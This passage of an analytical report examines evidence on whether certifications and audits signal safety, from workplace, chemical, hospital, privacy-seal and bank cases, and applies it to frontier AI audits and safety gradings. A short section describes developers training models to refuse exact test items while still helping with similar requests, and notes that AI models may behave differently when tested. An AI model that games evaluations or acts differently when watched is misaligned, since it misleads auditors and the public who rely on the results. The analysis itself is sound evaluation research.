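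Certified organisations may be safer because safer ones applied, which economists call selection, or because certification made them safer. Suppose factories without a certificate have 10 injuries a year throughout, while factories that get one go from 8 a year before applying to 6.4 afterwards. The certified factories then have 3.6 fewer injuries a year than the others, 2 because of selection and 1.6 because of certification.

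A buyer choosing a supplier can rely on the whole gap in injuries between certified and uncertified factories, whatever its cause. A government that wants to make the certificate compulsory should count only on the effect of certification, a 20% cut in injuries. If the remaining factories also improved by 20%, they would go from 10 injuries to 8. The early applicants would still be safer, at 6.4, but no one could identify them by their certificates.

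Selection can also work against the buyer. The firms with the worst records sometimes want a certificate most, because they gain the most from looking safe.

### Fewer injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis for today's ISO 45001. It required certain procedures but set no limit on injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the injury figures that American workplaces report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

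The researchers found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To isolate the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time, which removed any gap that existed before certification. Certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

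This is the best evidence that a certificate for procedures can reduce harm. It is not conclusive, because matching can't rule out that a new manager applied for the certificate and would have cut injuries anyway. The sample was also fairly small, with roughly 300 certified workplaces according to BSI, which sells such certificates. The result may not hold elsewhere. In Spain, firms in more dangerous sectors were more likely to hold the certificate, and it was only weakly linked to lower accident rates.

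Even if a certificate doesn't change how organisations behave, a regulator can learn something from which ones choose to get it. Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, studied a voluntary environmental certificate in Mexico and found that plants that could comply cheaply were more likely to get it. The authorities seem to have used the certificate to decide where to inspect, which led to more inspections and better targeting. They could not have used it this way if every plant had held one.

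### Chemical plants before and after outside checks

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies had to adopt the code to belong to the association, but for years no outsider checked whether they followed it. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group phoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only about 19 answered all nine.

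From 2005, Responsible Care members had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. The programme therefore offers rare evidence of what happens when an industry adds outside checks to a pledge, as the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to do.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied the pledge years using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Their slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give yearly rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants, so an outsider with only these figures would have had reason to avoid the members.

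But members may have run more hazardous plants to begin with. To separate selection from effect, the researchers used a factor that encouraged firms to join but did not itself affect accidents: the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the law already required it to reduce. A firm with a high share could take on the code's pollution promises at little extra cost, so it was more likely to join. With this method, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69%.

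That estimate is doubtful because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level and implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the code, nearly four times the rate at other plants. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents, or about 30%. Li and colleagues ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The code may have helped mainly in its early years, or other plants may have caught up.

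Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members polluted more than non-members and were cutting their toxic emissions more slowly, although the difference in speed was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants and corrected for selection into membership. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants, at a time when pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year.

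Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the same code had opposite results for accidents and pollution because firms had different reasons to reduce each. Preventing accidents takes mostly managers' attention and saves the firm money on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution takes new equipment, and the firm often gets nothing back. The gravest risks from frontier AI look more like pollution because both fall mainly on outsiders.

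In an essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King blamed the early results on the lack of inspections and penalties, and thought that the industry's reforms were starting to work. Later research doesn't confirm that they did. Li and colleagues compared the change in accidents at member plants after 2005 with the change at other plants. They estimated a relative increase of 0.09 accidents a year per 100 member plants, with a standard error of 0.27 and a 95% range from 0.44 fewer accidents to 0.62 more. Members averaged 0.81, so the result is consistent with the audits having halved accidents, but also with accidents having risen by three quarters.

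The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), used a smaller sample of 1,136 plants and again found no significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) also found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, though a 2013 draft of that work had reported a decline.

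### Hospitals that have all passed something

American hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, must pass either a state inspection or a review by an approved private accreditor. About three quarters pay for the private review, mostly from the Joint Commission. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections, using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over. The table gives the results, adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

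| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 points (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 points (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.6) |
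| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.17 | 3.35 | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |

Lam and colleagues' conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong. Accredited hospitals had four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients (a difference of 0.4 percentage points), and this missed statistical significance only because the researchers had set a stricter threshold than usual to account for making four comparisons.

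However, the difference may reflect which hospitals seek accreditation. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and most were rural, so accredited hospitals probably had advantages in money and staff that the adjustments didn't fully capture. The study compares hospitals at one time, so it can't separate the effect of accreditation from differences that already existed. It also can't show the effect of inspection itself, because the hospitals without accreditation could expect an unannounced state visit every year.

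Pellegrini (2019) objected that 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification, and that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. This count is weak evidence because many of the articles measured procedures that the accreditors themselves inspect. For example, Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked for the Joint Commission, found in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* that accredited hospitals scored marginally better on such measures.

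Fewer studies measure patients' health, but most of these also favour accreditation. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 with positive results, five without positive results and none that was negative overall. Some of these studies have weak designs. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation. But it compares the same hospitals before and after, and better treatment could have lowered those deaths anyway.

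*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoids the selection problem by comparing 1,984 hospitals with themselves, from three weeks before an unannounced Joint Commission visit to three weeks after it. Patients admitted during the week of the visit were less likely to die, and mortality then returned to its previous level. The hospitals were accredited the whole time, so the certificate can't explain the improvement. Staff seem to have taken more care while inspectors were present, which is an example of the problem of hidden effort.

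### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show that they respected their users' privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked sites that held the seal against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

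Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without. The seal's likelihood ratio for trustworthiness was therefore about 0.45, so a visitor who understood this would have more than halved the odds that a site was trustworthy on seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail tests of trustworthiness.

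TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn the seal and that every site that did had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. A site might correct its privacy policy to qualify and still send its users hundreds of emails a week, which the seal did not forbid. Certification may have improved every holder slightly while attracting so many bad sites that holders were still worse than average.

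Edelman also tested the seal against harms that TRUSTe never claimed it covered. That is harsh on TRUSTe, but it is a fair test because users seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. People could easily make the same mistake with an AI developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Holders of TRUSTe's certificate seem to have become less trustworthy as their number grew. Among all holders, not only the popular sites, the untrustworthy share rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman judged past holders by their later behaviour. TRUSTe reportedly revoked two certificates in its first ten years.

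A rival seal programme, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of the 287 sites with its seal in the sample, or 1%, were untrustworthy. That rate was lower than for uncertified sites, but with so few certified sites the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, certified sites were estimated to be more likely than uncertified ones to be untrustworthy. BBBOnLine also never became common. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones.

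### European banks that passed and then needed rescue

In July 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published a stress test of 91 banks. It estimated whether each would still have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, after two years of recession and falling markets. Eighty-four banks passed, including Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. Four months later, Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. In March 2011, the Irish central bank concluded that the same two banks needed another €18.5 billion in capital between them.

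The supervisors' successor, the European Banking Authority, ran a stricter test in July 2011, and 82 of 90 banks passed. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, came out with capital of 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets, more than double the 5% pass mark. In October, the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it and break it up. Dexia depended on short-term borrowing, and its lenders had lost confidence in it. The test measured banks' capital but not their ability to keep borrowing. Its scenario also didn't include a default by a eurozone government, although Dexia held a large amount of eurozone government debt.

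Both tests gave some information. The banks that failed in 2010 included Germany's Hypo Real Estate, which the state had already taken over. But because 84 of 91 banks passed, a result carried at most 0.39 bits of information on average, and the worst surprises came from banks that had passed.

Dexia's case also shows that a detailed grade helps only if the certifier has tested for the failure that actually happens. The authority published each bank's capital figure, and Dexia's was more reassuring than a pass alone.

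### Where the studies agree and conflict

| Certificate or pledge | How common it was | Who checked | What they checked | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 | Voluntary, partial | Outside auditors | Procedures | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Responsible Care, 1988–2001 | About a third of plants | No outside auditor | Procedures | Perhaps fewer accidents, more pollution |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | About a third of plants | Outside auditors | Procedures | No detectable change in either |
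| Hospital accreditation | Three quarters, the rest state-inspected | Private accreditors | Mostly procedures | Slightly fewer readmissions, perhaps fewer deaths |
| TRUSTe seal | Under 1% of popular sites | TRUSTe, mostly from sites' own statements | Privacy policies | Twice as many untrustworthy sites |
| European stress tests | Over 90% of tested banks | Public supervisors | Projected capital | Rescues within months of a pass |

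Outside checks do not fully explain the difference between the good and bad results. TRUSTe relied on what sites said about themselves and did badly, while OHSAS 18001 used auditors and did well. But Responsible Care made no detectable progress when it brought auditors in. Its members may already have made the cheap improvements by then, or the accident data may be too sparse to show a benefit. These explanations fit the emissions result less well, because plants report emissions every year and the pledge had failed on pollution. Results may also depend on how carefully the auditors worked, which these studies did not measure.

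The evidence is even less useful for deciding whether certifiers should check results instead of procedures, because nearly all of these certificates were for procedures. The stress tests came closest to measuring results, but they measured forecasts rather than actual outcomes. Some evidence supports reporting how fully an organisation complies. Lam and colleagues cite research on 31 Danish hospitals in which fully accredited hospitals had lower mortality than partially accredited ones.

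The favourable finding on workplace injuries depended on a comparison with uncertified workplaces. If every AI developer were certified, researchers could only compare harm before and after certification, and severe AI incidents are almost certainly too rare for that to work. The six developers in the earlier example would together have 0.24 severe incidents a year. If certification cut that by 20%, researchers would need about 1,500 years of records from before certification and another 1,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

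For minor incidents that happen 100 times as often, about 15 years on each side of the comparison would be enough. The comparison would still need a reliable count of those incidents from before certification began. The Illinois audit duty starts in January 2028, which leaves about a year to collect that count.

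## How paid auditors and gaming weaken a pass

Unlike the error-free certifier in the six-developer example, real auditors pass some unsafe developers by mistake, and others because they are the auditor's clients or prepared well for the test. An outsider who sees only the pass can't tell why a developer passed, so the pass's value as evidence depends on how often unsafe developers pass for any reason.

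Suppose half of all developers are safe, and an auditor passes 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 200 developers, 95 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones pass, so a developer with a pass has an 83% chance of being safe. If the auditor becomes so lenient that 90% of unsafe developers pass, that chance drops to 51%, barely above the 50% chance before the audit, even though 15 of the 200 developers still fail. A fail also becomes weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe, because one in three of the developers that fail is now safe, compared with one in 17 before.

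Unsafe developers can also pass more often by trying several auditors. If one goes to three independent auditors and shows outsiders only the best result, its chance of passing rises from 20% to 49% (1 − 0.8³). In the table, safe developers can try several auditors too.

| Audit | Unsafe developers that pass | Chance that a holder is safe | Information in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful auditor | 20% | 83% | 0.48 bits |
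| Up to three careful auditors | 49% | 67% | 0.32 bits |
| Up to ten careful auditors | 89% | 53% | 0.06 bits |
| One lenient auditor | 90% | 51% | 0.01 bits |

Trying another auditor helps an unsafe developer only if auditors sometimes disagree. If they all ran the same tests and made the same mistakes, a developer that failed with one would fail with all of them. It also helps only if the earlier failures stay secret. If outsiders knew a developer had failed twice before passing, they should put its chance of being safe at 2%.

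### Why certifiers keep rejections quiet

Sellers usually choose their certifier, and they prefer one that won't publicise a rejection. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) gives an example from credit ratings. A company that appealed against a disappointing rating and lost could pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the agency might never publish the rating. Agencies also sold advice on what rating a client could expect, so a client could withdraw before there was a rating to publish.

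A simple version of their model shows why forcing certifiers to publish rejections may not help. Suppose a seller's product is equally likely to be worth $10 million or $2 million to buyers, and the seller doesn't know which. A demanding certifier passes only the $10 million products. An easy certifier passes both kinds and rejects only products that nobody should buy. Going to a second certifier delays the sale, which costs the seller 10% of the sale price.

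If every seller used the easy certifier, certified products would sell for $6 million. But a seller could do better by trying the demanding certifier first. Half the time it would pass and get $10 million. If it failed, it would go to the easy certifier without disclosing the failure and get $5.4 million, allowing for the delay, for an average of $7.7 million. So all sellers start with the demanding certifier. Buyers then realise that any product with the easy certificate has already failed the demanding one, and pay only $2 million for it. Sellers end up with an average of $5.9 million, but buyers know what each product is worth.

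Now suppose a regulator makes certifiers publish rejections. A seller that starts with the demanding certifier can still expect $5.9 million, but one that goes straight to the easy certifier, with no rejection on its record, can expect $6 million. Every seller therefore chooses the easy certifier, so there are no rejections to publish and buyers can no longer tell the products apart. When sellers can also invest in quality, Farhi and colleagues find that this switch leads them to invest less.

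They also find that certifiers wouldn't agree among themselves to publish rejections, and that even a demanding certifier with no direct competitor would hide them. Their model leaves out random errors, so it doesn't count the benefit of exposing a developer that kept applying until it passed by chance. For AI developers, publishing rejections would work best if every auditor applied the same standard, because developers couldn't then choose an easier auditor.

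### Auditors hired by the plants they inspect

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had been hiring their own auditors since 1996. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their accreditation for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

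The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest, they changed four things:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, which was enough to cover honest work;
- they had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks;
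- in the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges put only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

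Across all pollutants, 56% of readings at these plants were truly within the limit, and auditors falsely reported about another 29% as within it. A report that a reading was within the limit therefore had at most a 66% chance of being true. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, which raised that chance to about 92% by the same calculation.

Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have run their filters only on those days. But this wouldn't explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore came from changing auditors' incentives, not just from finding more honest auditors.

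Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to accurate audits only when they expected the regulator to act on the results.

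The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affected the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own.

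Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The regulator was persuaded to change its rules. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, reports in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, that the regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015. 3ie, which helped fund the study, adds in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator also adopted predetermined fees.

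### Leaving the problem out of the audit

Even an honest auditor can give a misleading pass if the audit doesn't cover the developer's main weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Suppose each unsafe developer has a serious problem in one of these four areas, and the auditor examines only one area, chosen at random. An unsafe developer then has a one in four chance of being tested on its real weakness, in which case it passes 20% of the time. Otherwise it passes 95% of the time, as a safe developer would. Overall, unsafe developers pass 76% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that a developer is safe only from 50% to 55%. If developers know their own weaknesses and can choose the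 area, unsafe ones pass as often as safe ones and the pass is worthless, even though everything in the auditor's report may be true.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally. The break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's test environments, so an audit limited to the products OpenAI sells might have missed the danger.

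### Preparing for the test

Some preparation for a test, such as fixing a weakness that the test would expose, makes a developer safer. But a developer might instead train its model to refuse the exact requests in the test while it still helps with similar ones. The score would then improve much more than the model's safety.

The temptation to game an assessment grows with the value of the certificate. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in how they would behave if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can make themselves look better. As the rewards for looking good increase, their behaviour reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about how they would naturally behave.

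Suppose developer A would score 70 on a safety test without any rehearsal, and developer B would score 60, but B is better at rehearsing. For every $10 million that depends on the result, B rehearses enough to add 3 points, while A rehearses enough to add only 1. With $20 million at stake, A scores 72 and B scores 66, so a bar of 70 separates them correctly. With $50 million at stake, both score 75 and pass. With $100 million at stake, A scores 80 and B scores 90, and a customer who compared their scores would choose the riskier developer.

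This is a drawback of using government contracts to keep a common certificate valuable. Developers would work harder to keep the certificate, but some of that extra effort would go into rehearsal. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for those who could already see it. If insurers began to set premiums by a safety score that customers already used, developers would have more reason to game it, and customers might learn less from it.

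AI models may also behave differently when someone is testing them, which could make a pass misleading even if the developer did nothing to prepare the model for the test.

### Who counts as an auditor under the White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, but the published terms include none of the safeguards that worked in Gujarat. Each company picks its own auditor, and nobody has to repeat the auditor's tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai describes an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on safety controls it may have helped design.

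Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if the government required them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by an auditor, also argues for rules, partly so that careful auditors don't lose work to careless ones who charge less. Their business interest doesn't make them wrong about the gap, and *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), from the employers' trade publication Human Resources Director, also notes that the accord names no auditors.

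Strict accreditation of auditors calls for care because it could shut out small research groups that are good at finding dangerous capabilities but have never done a formal audit. Desai accepts that neither experience in traditional auditing nor technical skill alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

People with both kinds of experience may be hard to find. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist. If the first auditors learn the job from the companies that pay them, they may adopt those companies' views about which risks are worth checking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

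### What more independent auditors would cost

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to make auditors more independent, but they don't settle on a single way of paying them. The costs of their proposals depend heavily on how few frontier developers there are. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, such as Apollo Research, METR and the AI Underwriting Company, so they too could benefit from a larger market for audits.

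Their most ambitious proposal is a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw auditors' accreditation. It could also repeat some of their tests. Repeating 20% of readings was enough to make a difference in Gujarat, where there were hundreds of plants. But if six AI developers each had one audit a year, a 20% chance of a repeat would mean about one repeat a year across the industry. An auditor with a single client would wait five years on average to be checked. The overseer would probably need to recheck at least part of every audit, and a full recheck could double the cost.

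The overseer would also compete with auditors and developers for the same few experts. If there were only three or four accredited auditors, the overseer might hesitate to ban one, because developers could then struggle to find a replacement.

An overseer wouldn't by itself stop auditors from depending on their clients for income. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. When the United States created its accounting overseer in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option is a fund like Gujarat's. Developers would pay a levy into it, and an independent administrator would assign and pay the auditors.

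If a thorough audit cost $20 million, as in the earlier example, the fund would need $120 million a year for six developers. These companies could easily afford that. Setting the right fee would be harder, since auditors would skip expensive tests if the fee were too low. A newly assigned auditor would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where this takes a lot of effort, but a longer assignment also gives an auditor more time to become friendly with the company.

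Other proposals need less money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, though disclosure would leave those ties in place. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and audit firms. An auditor who hoped for a job at a developer would then have less reason to please it. But many of the people best able to test frontier models have probably worked for a developer, so a long cooling-off period could worsen the shortage of auditors.

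Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor or a narrow scope. But a fixed list of tests could soon be out of date, so Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also want to protect the audit criteria from gaming. Keeping the tests secret would make it harder for developers to rehearse, but insurers and customers would then struggle to judge how demanding the tests were. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing the standard in advance, using new test questions each time and releasing them afterwards.

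## What graded assessments show about developers with the same credentials

Two non-profits have graded frontier AI developers in more detail than a pass/fail certificate could, and both found wide gaps between companies with the same credentials. SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk, scored twelve companies that had published a safety framework, and the best score was more than four times the worst. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded five of the six companies that later signed the White House accord, and their grades ranged from C+ to F. Both assessments depend heavily on what each company chooses to publish, so the gaps in actual risk could be larger or smaller than the gaps in the grades.

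### Twelve safety frameworks, scored from 34% to 8%

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' safety frameworks share, such as schedules for testing models and arrangements for oversight, but notes that some frameworks differ substantially. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) measured how much they differ. They scored the companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework, using 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries.

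One criterion is whether the framework states, at least in words, how much risk the company will accept in each area of danger. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, where 0% means the framework never mentions the matter, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 100% means the answer is exemplary. Meta scored 75% because it described the catastrophes it meant to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI scored 50%, having set a limit for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and scored 10%.

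The researchers weighted each criterion by how much they thought it mattered. Four areas count equally towards the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Firm promises that say a company "will" do something score higher than loose ones that say it "may consider" it.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18%, the median, and xAI and Nvidia scored 16%. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, with 11%, 10% and 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

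All twelve companies had published a framework, so having one explains none of the variance in their scores. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 would have met a pass mark of 22%, and whether a company met it would have explained 69% of the variance. SaferAI's researchers had already done the reading needed to issue a credential much more informative than "has a framework".

The low scores partly reflect a demanding scale, which the researchers call aspirational, but the companies could raise their scores by adopting each other's practices. Anthropic scored 100% for saying how often it would test its models, G42 scored 90% for its risk committee, and OpenAI scored 90% for the group that advises its leaders on safety. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median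 is 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers don't have to invent them. In risk analysis, it would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do risk analysis well.

A company that copied a competitor's text would become safer only if it then did what the text promised. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in AI capability. This may be because companies with weaker models can publish ambitious promises they don't expect to have to keep soon.

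Some criteria did not distinguish between the companies. For example, all twelve scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A result shared by every developer, whether a pass or a fail, doesn't show how they differ, although a universal fail does show a regulator where the whole industry is weak.

### Five accord signatories, from a C+ to an F

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety tests, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter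 grade in the areas they knew best. The institute turned the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

Anthropic again came first, with 2.66. Outside the United States, the Chinese companies Z.ai (Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47, and Mistral of France came last with 0.33. The table shows how the companies that signed the White House accord did in both assessments.

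| Accord signatory | Framework score, SaferAI | Index score | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 16% | 0.65 | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |

*Anthropic tops 2026 AI safety index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, calls the fifth company "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)". That company's grade covers SpaceX's AI business, not its rocket business.

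The reviewers finished before the accord existed, so their grades show what kinds of company signed it, not how signing affected them. The companies that went on to sign averaged 1.78 on the index and the others averaged 0.64, a difference that explains about half of the variance among the nine companies. More than 90% of the remaining variance is among the signatories. xAI signed but scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, so a customer who always preferred a signatory could end up with the worse-graded company.

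Letter grades lose some of this detail. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The scores are more useful than the letters here, though the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean much.

### How well the grades measure actual risk

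A company may be more careful or less careful than its written framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public report on a model's testing. They also scored whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for promising outside audits and then hire a weak auditor.

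The index includes some direct evidence, such as how models perform on safety tests and how companies have responded to serious incidents. But the institute can't verify most of what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also can't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

Companies that disclose more give reviewers more to credit. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and those five took the top five places. The more open companies may also be more careful, or their answers may simply have given the reviewers more favorable information. xAI had answered the previous questionnaire but not this one, and its grade fell from a D to an F. OpenAI and Z.ai answered and their grades fell too, so answering didn't prevent a lower grade.

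The index also counts some of the credentials that outsiders might want it to examine. It rewards companies for signing the Seoul commitments, signing the EU code and answering its own questionnaire, though these are only three of its 37 indicators.

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and this can change how companies rank. Suppose two companies are graded only on safety tests and their record of incidents. The first gets a B (3.0) for tests and an F (0) for incidents, while the second gets a C (2.0) and a D (1.0). A reviewer who gives tests 70% of the weight scores the first company 2.1 and the second 1.7. A reviewer who gives tests 30% scores them 0.9 and 1.3. Averaging the two reviewers' scores gives both companies 1.5, even though each reviewer rated one company above the other. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how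 much its reviewers disagreed. The largest gaps are safer to rely on. Anthropic scored higher than xAI in all six areas, so no weighting of the areas could put xAI ahead.

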